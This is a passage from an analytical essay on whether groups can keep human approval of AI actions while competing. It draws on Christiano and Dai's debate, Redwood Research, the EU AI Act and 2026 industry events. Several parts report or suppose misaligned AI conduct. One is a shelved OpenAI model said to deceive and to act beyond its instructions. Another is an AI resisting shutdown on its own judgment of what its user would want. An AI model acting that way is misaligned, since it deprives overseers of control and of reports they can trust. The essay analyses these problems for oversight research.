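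By this standard, if sorting leaves the manager to read five proposals out of 100, only those five have human approval. When she approves a standing rule, she isn't approving each purchase made under it. An AI that predicts her decisions may serve her well, but a group that acts on those predictions is delegating those actions to the AI, even if it calls the software a reviewer.

### Deferring on some tasks but not others

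Giving up approval for some tasks may still be the best choice. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, discusses a possible future in which people hand over almost everything to AIs, including strategy and the development of later AIs. It also describes partial deference, in which people trust AIs completely on some tasks but check them on others or do the work themselves. For example, if AIs were safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, people could keep making those choices until later AIs were good enough.

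The easiest tasks to hand over are those whose results people can check with little effort. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests starting with research problems that have a numerical score, such as making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Anyone can measure how well the AI did, so even an AI that people don't fully trust can do the work. People would still decide which scores are worth improving and have more time to do so.

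Evidence from political science suggests a similar division. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A reviewing group might therefore let its AI design a market study without approval, but have a person decide which markets to investigate. This division could soon be out of date, since Hall and Myers also mention broader tests in which AI already outperforms experts at directing its own research.

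One objection is that the tasks can't be separated neatly. The person who chooses the strategy relies on forecasts, summaries and options the AI has prepared, much as the Patriot crews relied on the machine's description of the aircraft. A person who chooses among three options may have little influence if the AI left out a better fourth. Occasionally doing their own research would make people less dependent on the AI, though it would take time.

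The work people keep also becomes the slowest part. Redwood Research thinks that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster. At that speed, a sixteen-hour wait for a manager's decision equals 20 days of working time for the AI. Redwood Research expects a move from partial to full deference to AIs once they are good enough, because human thinking could quickly become very uncompetitive.

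That argument assumes developers have separately made sure the AIs aren't secretly working against them. Even then, Redwood Research considers deferring in a rush hugely risky and would much prefer to buy more time for safety work first. It recommends handing over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, since it expects weaker AIs to be easier to oversee and less likely to deceive people. Even under full deference, it wants people to keep control of long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth.

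## Can people let AI compete now and decide what they want later?

In 2021 Christiano proposed a way to give people time for the long-run questions that Redwood Research would leave to them. He feared that competition would settle these questions before people could, by pushing them to adopt whichever ideas spread best and to delegate to whichever AI is available soonest. He wanted people to be able to hold views they really believe, and to delegate only when they trust an AI's judgment more than their own.

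Christiano's two competitors, Alice and Bob, could also agree to pause the competition until they have worked out what they want. They would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, since a new factory might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano does not rule out such a pause, but he thinks it is uncertain and far enough off that people need a stopgap. Alice and Bob could instead compete first and deliberate afterwards, as people can today. But after many years of competing, they would be different people and might reach different conclusions.

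Aligned AI might let people compete now and decide what they want later. Alice tells her AI to earn money, negotiate for her and keep her safe, and Bob does the same. The AIs gather influence that can be put to many uses, so neither owner has to choose one yet. As the AIs improve, Alice's own contribution to the competition becomes too small to matter, and she can spend her time working out what she wants. Once she knows, she tells her AI how to use what it has gathered. If the AI has protected her well, the competition will have had little effect on her conclusions, and she will be about as wealthy as if she had reached them sooner.

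In the running example, the group's members could keep up with rivals while spending ten years arguing about whether they want to be rich, but only if no manager had to approve each purchase in the meantime. A group gets the full benefit of Christiano's proposal only if it stops reviewing the actions its AI takes to compete.

### What the owners hand over

*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. People hand over decisions when they let AIs decide alone or approve whatever the AIs recommend. They hand over trust when the AIs could betray them and they rely on the AIs not to. Either can happen without the other. For example, an AI with a £100 budget and no other powers can make every purchase itself but can't do its owner much harm.

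Suppose Alice lets an AI manage her wealth now and plans to decide later what the money is for. She relies on the AI more each year because it controls more of her wealth. If it ignores her when she tells it what she wants, she may have no other way to get the money back. In ordinary delegation, an owner might lose a factory but keep the company, so this proposal depends much more on alignment.

Alice can still monitor the AI in the meantime. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano says he wants AI that keeps him informed about its behaviour and helps him find out whether he built the right AI, correct any mistakes, clarify his preferences, and acquire resources and remain in effective control of them. With an AI like this, Alice would give up only the power to make it wait for her. It could still report to her every evening and change course when she objected.

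A small experiment suggests that owners may not learn much from such reports. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a one-week marketplace for employees at the company's San Francisco office. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees took part in December 2025, each with a budget of $100. Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and at what price, and Claude agents then handled every negotiation and deal. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not realise they were getting worse deals.

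The weaker agents were worse at bargaining, but nothing in this account suggests that they were disloyal. An agent can be intent-aligned and still bargain badly. The difference hardly matters over a week with $100, but an owner who returns after ten years to find her wealth doubled may not know that a better agent would have quadrupled it. She could find out by comparing her results with other people's every few months, which would not delay any of her AI's deals.

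### Strategies the owner does not understand

Wei Dai doubted that an AI could respect its user's present judgment and still compete. People make mistakes about what serves their long-run goals. An AI that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that pursues the goals directly, and unaligned rivals can exploit the mistakes. Dai made a similar point in the chess example, about people who insist on choosing their own moves.

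One such mistake is failing to see why something is valuable. Dai mentioned strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take a long time to develop. Suppose the reviewing group's AI recommends buying a disused harbour because a chain of events will make it essential in eight years. The manager can't follow the reasoning and refuses. A rival whose AI needs no permission buys the harbour, so the group fails to match a strategy its own AI had already found.

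Dai also suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two ways. Some of Christiano's earlier writing described an AI with modest aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Such an AI sounds safe but wouldn't be competitive. An AI told to acquire influence for its user could compete, but the user would find it much harder to check.

Christiano replied that he meant preferences on reflection, which are what the user would want the AI to do next if the user could think about it for long enough. A reader illustrated the idea with the chess program AlphaZero, which makes a quick first guess about the best next move and then improves on it with a long search. On this view, the AI should buy the harbour if the manager would want it to after thinking it through, even if she would refuse today.

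Christiano defined preferences this way because most users want to stay in control and well informed but can't always tell whether they are. An AI that aimed only to make them feel in control could easily meet that goal but would be useless. He also argued that if a user expects rivals' resources to prove more useful than their own, the AI serves that user better by gathering the same resources the rivals do. Even an AI that knew nothing about its user could look for strategies that help with many different goals.

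Another participant objected that people who reflect for a long time will disagree with their present selves about many things, since changing one's mind is the point of reflecting. An AI that acts on what the user would want after reflection is therefore likely to upset the user now. Dai shared this confusion. Christiano answered that an AI that understood people well enough to follow this argument should be right, on average, when it goes against what the user currently says.

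The disagreement is sharpest when the user wants to switch the AI off. As a technical term, "corrigible" originally meant that an AI cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. One commenter pointed out that an AI might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and so resist the shutdown. Christiano replied that satisfying people's preferences on reflection differs from being corrigible, and that people might on reflection prefer an AI that is not corrigible. He added that it might be wise to make AIs accept correction in every case, as a safeguard, even when people would on reflection prefer something else.

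That safeguard restores part of what the reviewing group wanted, because the manager can stop an AI whose plans alarm her. But if she stops it whenever she doesn't understand a plan, she is back to refusing the harbour. Dai distinguished between understanding a plan oneself and having a reliable procedure, perhaps with help from other AIs, for judging whether it is good. A manager who relies on such a procedure can use a wider range of strategies, but the procedure takes time and she has to trust the AIs that help her.

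Christiano's answer explains how an aligned AI could match its rivals in principle. His answer is hard to test because nobody has a record of what people would want after years of thought. Baig and colleagues found that it is difficult to predict even what safety researchers want now. The manager of an ordinary factory would probably want the same things for it after years of thought as now, so Dai's objection matters little there. It matters most for unusual strategies with distant payoffs, which may also decide who ends up with the most influence.

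### What cannot wait

Alice can postpone deciding what her money is for, but her AI will need some answers from her long before then.

Some of these concern irreversible commitments. An AI that can make binding promises might gain an advantage today by giving away part of the future, and Alice can't judge how much to give away until she knows what she values. Owners might also use AI to bind themselves permanently to a view they would later have abandoned. Christiano was inclined to forbid some kinds of binding commitment for this reason, though he called such rules paternalistic.

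Some bargains can only be made before it is clear who will win. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with 90% of the world's resources. Both might gladly promise in advance that the winner will treat the loser well, but once one of them has won, the winner has much less reason to agree. If they negotiate at a human pace while their AIs compete at full speed, one of them may have won before they finish.

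Christiano suggested that two people with competing AIs could quickly make a minimal agreement not to look at the results until they had worked out a better agreement. They could also agree to divide resources later according to an accurate prediction of what they would have decided before knowing who won. More strangely, the winner could simulate a version of the other person who had won, and negotiate with them without knowing which of the two was in the simulation. He described these ideas as weird and said he had no real answer to the problem. The first seems the most practical, but an owner who doesn't know how her AI is doing can't supervise it closely.

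Persuasion is a danger throughout. If Alice's AI does whatever she wants, Bob can change what she wants instead of defeating her AI. She could protect herself by cutting off contact with other people, but she learns from them and may need them to help her think well. The threat also brings back the race, because each of them has a motive to become smarter faster, either to manipulate the other or to resist manipulation. One commenter feared that deliberation would survive only in small groups of people who trusted each other, and that these groups could not share their insights with outsiders. Christiano did not expect people to separate competition from deliberation completely where persuasion is involved. He suggested that they might deliberate apart for a long time, or agree early on not to use certain kinds of manipulation.

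The AI also has to know which means are acceptable before it makes its first purchase. Christiano describes it as pursuing resources the user considers valuable, without causing harm the user would consider serious. But the group had never decided how much it minded polluting a river. If its AI buys the factory while the members are still thinking, they may conclude ten years later that they minded a great deal. Until they decide, they could forbid anything that a substantial number of them might come to regret. This would rule out some profitable deals, but the AI could make the rest without waiting for approval.

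The list of such questions may keep growing. Another commenter argued that competition gets stranger and more complex over time, partly because rivals try to surprise each other with new moves. In unfamiliar situations, Alice may not know what she wants, and her AI may be unable to guess. She then has to think about the contest she was trying to ignore, and the commenter expected owners to be overwhelmed quickly. The commenter has a point, because faster AIs would raise new questions faster while Alice thought at the same speed. Telling the AI to keep her options open when in doubt would settle many of these questions, but not which of two options to give up.

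### Waiting together and waiting alone

A commenter asked how long people would have to deliberate before space travel separated them, since ships sent far enough apart could never communicate again and their passengers could not reach decisions together. Christiano replied that there would be an enormous amount of time for thinking before anyone left the solar system, if time is measured by how much thinking fast computers can do. The commenter pointed out that this doesn't help biological humans, who might still be deliberating when the first ships were ready. Christiano agreed that humans deliberate slowly, and conceded that the period he had been imagining, ten years or more and perhaps a generation, might be unrealistic.

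His best guess was that some people, perhaps many, would go on deliberating for years or decades as biological humans on Earth before deciding what to do with their share of resources. Before that, fast agreements would protect them from losing heavily to quicker competitors. He thought this outcome was more likely than any other he had in mind, but not especially likely.

Christiano also estimated that a year's delay reduces the value of the future by about a billionth. One reason to expect a small figure, he writes elsewhere, is that astronomical events take billions of years, while human choices might change the date of space settlement by decades. If the resources within reach dwindle over roughly a billion years, starting one year later forfeits about a billionth of them, and starting ten years later forfeits about a hundred-millionth.

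This is the loss if everybody waits. A group that waits alone loses its share of the resources to its rivals. The total hardly changes, so Christiano's estimate doesn't include this loss. The table shows what happens to one of two equal groups over ten years, assuming that a group that stops competing also stops growing.

| During the ten years | Group's share afterwards if rivals grow 3% a year | Group's share afterwards if rivals double yearly |
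|---|---|---|
| Both groups stop and deliberate | 50% | 50% |
| The group stops and deliberates alone | 43% | 0.1% |
| The group deliberates while its AI competes without review | 50% | 50% |
| The group deliberates while its AI competes, with review that slows its growth rate to 90% of its rival's | 49% | 33% |

With yearly doubling, a group that stops while others continue loses nearly everything and ends up with 0.1% of resources, although society as a whole loses almost nothing. Christiano's proposal would prevent this. If the group keeps human review, its share still falls from half to a third, which is much better than stopping but worse than trusting its AI. At present growth rates, review lowers its share by about one percentage point.

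Starting late might matter less in space than these figures suggest. The commenter noted that if journeys take thousands of years, arrival times may vary so much that a delay of a few decades makes little difference. Suppose two groups send probes to the same star, and each journey takes 1,000 years on average, with a standard deviation of 100 years. A group that launches ten years late still arrives first about 47% of the time. If the standard deviation is only one year, the late group almost never arrives first. Christiano thought speed would matter at first mainly for reaching nearby stars, if whoever arrived first could claim them. He expected people to abandon that rule before they settled space.

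An agreement would help groups that deliberate slowly only if the parties could enforce it. They would also have to negotiate it quickly, and a group that insisted on reading every clause at its own pace could miss its chance to join. But one agreement might protect the group for decades, so its members would have good reason to settle their minimum terms in advance and keep someone ready to approve a deal.

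### Would people think well without competition?

Shielding deliberation from competition also removes a check on bad thinking. Christiano gave three examples of people who would normally lose influence. Alice never wants to consider what her resources are for, Bob's community reasons so poorly that it reaches absurd conclusions, and Charlie is so careless that he would eventually build a misaligned AI. If their AIs protect them from all consequences, they could devote enormous resources to projects that no one really likes. Christiano still favoured separating deliberation from competition, but he found it a little frightening.

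Dai was more worried. He suggested that people may have learnt to reason as well as they do only because of competition. Societies took up the habits of the European Enlightenment largely because they were conquered, wanted to avoid conquest, or wanted to match others' living standards. Without such pressure, standards of reasoning might drift as fashions in clothing do, since people hold beliefs partly to impress each other. New technology can unintentionally have the same effect, and Dai thought cable news and social media already had. Christiano saw little evidence that such decline becomes permanent. Dai replied that he had no direct evidence about the far future, but thought the present decline was severe.

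Dai thought that people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly. Christiano guessed they would lose 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones, so it might prevent about five percentage points of the 20. Neither man derived his estimate from data, and the gap depends largely on whether people eventually recover from bad ideas. Christiano thought the easy losses would come mainly from people locking in a poor view before they could recover.

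Even by Christiano's lower figures, waiting is worthwhile for society as a whole. If ten more years of deliberation reduced the expected loss by one percentage point, the gain would be a million times the loss from the delay. Waiting would be far worse for a group that had to stop competing for those ten years, since with yearly doubling it would lose 99.8% of the resources it was deliberating about.

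More time may not be enough. In more recent comments, Dai argues that good deliberation about values needs at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to answer philosophical questions. People would need a method for reflecting on values that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. He adds that morality is in large part a contest for status, which people seldom admit because doing so would lower their own status. If so, Alice may keep competing with Bob in the discussions that her AI was supposed to keep free of competition. Christiano hoped that people could keep some of the discipline of competition by choosing safer forms of it, such as countries competing to be good places to live instead of fighting wars.

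An essay from Forethought takes nearly the opposite view and argues for handing reflection itself to AIs. Its author expects AIs to make much better decisions than people on many important subjects, and worries that AIs would otherwise lock in the moral beliefs of 21st-century people. These AIs would need to be able to change their judgments as they thought about philosophy. The author is also very worried about AIs without moral aims that maximise profit and take control of most of the world's resources. Delegating reflection would remove the slowest step in Christiano's proposal, since the AIs could work out what to do with the resources as fast as they gathered them. But if the AIs reasoned badly about values, their owners would have no considered view of their own to check the AIs' conclusions against.

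## Can reviewing groups get their rivals to slow down too?

Reviewing groups could keep pace with faster rivals by slowing them down. Christiano points out in his essay on strategy-stealing that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it. If groups with 99% of the world's resources require human approval, they might be able to make groups with the other 1% require it too.

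Reviewing groups could offset the advantage of skipping review by taxing groups that delegate, without banning delegation. Christiano suggests a similar tax on savers, which a majority could use to win back ground from people who spend less now because they care more about the far future. If review slows a group's growth to 90% of its rival's, and growth is proportional to reinvested profit, taking a tenth of the delegating group's profits would make their growth rates equal. The tax office would have to know which groups delegate, but it wouldn't have to examine each decision.

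The tax would have to rise as AI got faster. With an hour of review for every nine hours of AI work, a 10% tax is enough. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the reviewing group grows at only 47% of its rival's rate, so the tax has to be 53%. If it becomes a hundred times faster, the tax has to be 92%, which is close to a ban.

A tax or a ban also has to come into force while the reviewing groups are still the majority. A delegating group that starts with 1% of resources might take anywhere from little more than a year to more than a thousand years to catch up, depending on how fast the economy grows. If most large groups have already started to delegate, they can outvote the groups that still review.

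### Would the rivals rather review?

A group may not need to force its rivals to slow down if they also want to check what their AIs do. Suppose two equal groups, A and B, each choose to review or delegate for ten years in an economy that doubles yearly. As before, reviewing slows a group's growth to 90% of the normal rate, so a group that reviews while the other delegates ends up with a third of their combined resources. Each group scores one point for each percent of the combined resources it holds at the end. Suppose also that one unreviewed AI is enough to cause accidents that harm both groups, so each scores 30 extra points if they both review. The table gives A's score first and B's second.

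| | B reviews | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | 80, 80 | 33, 67 |
| **A delegates** | 67, 33 | 50, 50 |

If B reviews, A does better by reviewing too, with 80 points instead of 67. If B delegates, A does better by delegating, with 50 instead of 33. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each group will review if it trusts the other to, and with these payoffs A needs to believe there is at least a 57% chance that B will review. Inspections that raised A's estimate from 50% to 60% would change its decision, even if nobody was fined.

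Now suppose reviewing together is worth only 10 extra points, so each group scores 60 if both review. A then does better by delegating, no matter what B does. B is in the same position, so both delegate and score 50. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and more trust doesn't solve it, because A would delegate even if it knew B would review.

A fine of more than seven points would make A keep an agreement to review. But if inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than 70 points, and an offender has only 67. If inspectors catch too few offenders, no fine an offender can pay is large enough.

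In a third case, B gets nothing from review. It scores 50 whether both groups review or both delegate, so it has no reason to prefer an agreement. A small payment might persuade it to agree if A would otherwise delegate too, but wouldn't persuade rivals like Carlsmith's locusts, which want only to consume resources as fast as possible.

It is hard to tell from public statements which of these games real groups are playing. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders in September 2026 in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. But a company would want its rivals to slow down in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. The games differ in what the company does once it is confident its rivals have slowed down.

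### Making everyone wait at the stock exchange

Some stock exchanges have tried to make speed less valuable, and they can enforce their rules easily because every order passes through their computers. One method is a speed bump, which delays incoming orders. The American exchange IEX sends orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds.

An equal delay for everyone doesn't change who wins a race. Two orders that enter IEX's coil 46 microseconds apart also leave it 46 microseconds apart. The coil is useful because IEX receives prices from other exchanges without sending them through it, so when a price changes elsewhere, IEX can adjust certain waiting orders before a fast trader's order leaves the coil.

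Other exchanges delay only some orders. In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha began to impose a delay of one to three milliseconds on orders that accepted an existing offer, but not on orders that only posted a new one. This gave traders time to withdraw an outdated offer before anyone could take it. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that the change raised trading costs across the Canadian market, but a Bank of Canada working paper by Lisa Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that it affected those costs.

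The other method is the frequent batch auction, which Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at one price. If the British share is on offer at 500p when news from Chicago makes it worth 501p, every firm that sees the news before the period ends can bid, so the firms compete on price and push it up towards 501p. The seller also has time to cancel the offer. A lead of 46 microseconds matters only if the news arrives in the last 46 microseconds of the period, which happens about one time in 2,000.

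Aquilina and colleagues estimated from records of London's trading races that eliminating such races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. The market they studied still had races, so the figure is a forecast of what batch auctions could achieve. Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to hold an auction every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

A tenth of a second puts fast and slow machines on equal terms, but it is too short for a person to approve an order. The mechanism could still help reviewing groups in slower contests, provided the waiting period starts when the opportunity appears. If a law instead made every buyer wait sixteen hours after submitting a bid, the reviewing group would still submit its bid for the second factory sixteen hours late and then wait another sixteen. But if the seller opened all bids at noon on Tuesday, as sealed-bid tenders already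 do at a set time, the manager could read the proposal at nine and neither group would have an advantage.

However, an exchange can only slow trading on its own market, and traders who dislike a speed bump can usually trade the same shares elsewhere. NYSE American, a smaller sister exchange of the New York Stock Exchange, introduced a delay like IEX's in 2017 and dropped it in 2019.

### Human oversight under European law

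A government can apply a rule to a whole market. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

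This duty has not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and border control. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and toys, the duty starts on 2 August 2028. The original date for the Annex III uses was August 2026, but it was pushed back because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

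Systems already in use before the start date are exempt unless their designs change significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore gain by launching early and changing little. The advantage may be small, because a year-old AI system is usually out of date.

Even when it applies, Article 14 will do little to equalise review delays. A company can generally comply by giving someone who watches the system the power to stop it, so its AI can still act at once. A rival that approves every action in advance would still be just as far behind. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. There, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, except in some law enforcement and border cases. The manager's factory purchase isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

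Inspectors can check whether a system has a working stop control, whether it keeps records and whether its operators have had training, but they can't easily tell whether the person at the screen was paying attention. The Commission's AI Office will supervise systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. It can demand access to those systems, inspect business premises and appoint outside auditors. National authorities will supervise most of the others.

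The AI Office can also fine a company that ignores its orders up to 5% of its average daily turnover in the previous financial year for each day it fails to comply. Because the limit is based on the previous year, it is a smaller share of current turnover for companies that grow faster. If a company's turnover doubles every year, the maximum is about 2.5% of its current daily turnover. If turnover doubled every month, it would be about 0.001%.

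### A promise about nuclear weapons

Rival governments have agreed on human approval for at least one kind of decision. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this in its account of the meeting.

Neither government can check whether the other keeps this promise. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether the software connecting them to a president waits for approval. A government could also remove the approval step in a crisis without moving anything visible to satellites.

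The promise may hold anyway, because neither leader has much to gain by breaking it. A president who lets a machine start a nuclear war gives up the most important decision in the job, whatever the other side does. The United States had already adopted this policy for its own weapons in 2022, so it conceded nothing new in Lima. Leaders would be tempted to break the promise if they feared that an attack could kill them before they could respond. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between the two countries, but one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner.

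The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI to detect an attack or advise on a response. A president with ten minutes to decide could still depend on the machine as heavily as the Patriot crews did. Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than China, was not a party to the statement.

### When one company waits

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, though no rule required its competitors to do the same. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security and monitoring. This affected some of the work on its next model, Astra. The company delayed some larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August.

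Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also extended its safety tests in early August because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. A model with these abilities could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. But Anthropic saw no need for a slowdown of its own, because it considered its existing safeguards strong enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

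The payoff table does not represent this disagreement. Both companies may have wanted to be careful and differed only about how much care was enough. An agreement to review would also have to specify how much is enough. Otherwise, each company could sincerely believe that it was keeping the agreement and the other was not.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). It planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the successor had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. OpenAI was therefore reviewing a model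 whose alignment it doubted, so it had a much stronger reason to wait than a manager has with an aligned AI.

The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month it wrote, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI stayed close to the front. GPT-6.1 Astra should have appeared in October. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index of model capabilities kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, although only selected users had access to it. In November, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

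This evidence doesn't show that shelving a model does a company little harm, or that it lost OpenAI first place. Nobody knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have ranked, or whether it would have driven customers away by what it did in their systems. OpenAI also had other new products to sell, since GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna had all come out that September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

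The loss may also have been too small to show up in a ranking. If OpenAI's business doubles every year and the decision set it back by a month, it would be about 6% smaller than without the delay. A loss that size may not change a company's rank, and its rank can fall just because a competitor had a good month. The index also measures model capability, while revenue and customers are closer to what flexible influence means. To estimate how much delay sets a company back, researchers would need data on many releases, including some delayed for reasons unrelated to the model's quality.

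A company that slows down alone can also make its restraint conditional on what its rivals do. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. This policy suits the assurance game, where a group should review as long as the others do. But if several companies adopted the same condition, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their requirements.

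OpenAI also proposes to develop safety standards with other leading labs, with or without government support, and to seek internationally compatible ways of deciding when AI development should slow down or stop.

### A month for the government

A delay would put a leading developer at less of a disadvantage if all its leading rivals were delayed at the same time. In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release.

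Such a period could help careful companies just as the seller who opens all bids at noon on Tuesday helps careful bidders. A developer could spend three weeks on its own safety review while the government examines the model, and still release it no later than a rival that did no review of its own. This works only if the government accepts models whose internal review isn't finished. If it wants the final version, the careful company starts its 30 days three weeks after its rival.

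So far, the government has treated companies less equally. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. When officials can decide case by case, they can delay one company and let another proceed.

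The government knows which models it has received, but outsiders can't check whether it treats companies alike, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework as of early November, according to The Information.

The delay applies to release, so a developer can use a model for its own work before then. If the model helps design its successor, delaying its release by a month doesn't hold up that research. Some of OpenAI's stricter requirements also apply to internal development.

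A developer abroad has little reason to join a voluntary American scheme. If its business doubles yearly and its American competitors each lose 30 days once, those competitors end up about 5.5% smaller relative to it. The loss doesn't grow with every model, because the Americans can train the next one while they wait.

### Approval without attention

The easiest way to evade a rule requiring human approval is to appear to follow it. A group that must have a person approve every action can hire someone to click "yes" all day. It then moves almost as fast as a group with no approval step, while groups that review honestly still fall behind. In the payoff table, the group that evades the rule scores 67 points.

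An inspector could plant bad proposals to test the reviewers, as an employer might, but this would take some secrecy and a lot of knowledge about each business. Checking how long a group waited is much simpler, because it only requires an independent record of when a proposal arrived and when the AI acted on it.

A compulsory wait removes the competitive reason for skipping review. If the AI can't sign until the wait ends, the group saves no time by skipping the review, and careful reading costs it only the manager's salary. The wait doesn't catch mistakes by itself, since a manager can ignore a proposal for sixteen hours as easily as for five minutes. But rule-makers may get more real review by requiring a delay than by requiring attention, because they can check that a group waited and mostly can't check how carefully the manager read.

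A group's AI could get around a waiting period by filing proposals for fifty factories on Monday and then buying whichever looked best on Tuesday. Mosaic Finance accused its rivals on Eurex of something similar. A fee for each proposal would discourage this, but it would also discourage honest groups from keeping several options open. The fee would therefore have to be small compared with the price of a factory and large compared with the cost of generating a proposal.

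### Rivals outside the rule

A rule that covers only some groups may leave them worse off than no rule, because groups outside it gain an advantage over those that comply. Rule-makers can use trade to extend their reach. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results that people use there. If most groups review, they could similarly refuse to sell scarce machinery to those that delegate. They would then have to track the machines, which is easier than tracking decisions.

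Trade gives the reviewing majority less control over a group that needs little from them. A country with its own factories, computing power and customers could let its AIs act without waiting for human review and reinvest the profits at home. The faster it grew, the sooner the others would have to decide whether to follow, negotiate or use force, and using force could do more harm than the unreviewed contracts.

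### The power to enforce

An authority that can slow down everyone's AI has a great deal of power. Carlsmith points out that people who ask for more control from above usually imagine their favourite version of it and often get a worse one. One danger he lists is that the authority acts like a guild or monopoly and keeps newcomers out. A law requiring human review could easily have this effect, because a large company can afford reviewers in three time zones and a new competitor with four employees can't. Established companies might therefore support strict rules for reasons unrelated to safety.

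Carlsmith also notes that societies may need similar control for other reasons, such as keeping people from using technologies that could destroy everything. If they build that control anyway, also enforcing review adds less danger. But that control could focus on a few dangerous technologies, while a general review rule would apply to every AI that signs contracts.

Legal safeguards can limit an enforcer's power, but they also make enforcement slower. Under the EU's new regulation, the AI Office must tell a company its preliminary findings before it rules against it. Where national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the court checks that the use of force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fines. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system that only the Office supervises, the Office has up to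 four months just to say whether it will act, and a company that doubled in size every month would be sixteen times larger by then.

An enforcer could keep up by letting AI find and punish offenders without human approval. But it would then be delegating too, and the majority would have to trust its AI more than anyone else's. The alternative is to keep each rule narrow enough for slow enforcers to enforce. For example, an exchange can run a batch auction without knowing anything about the traders' other business. A government trying to stop every AI from acting without approval would have to monitor every computer that could run one.
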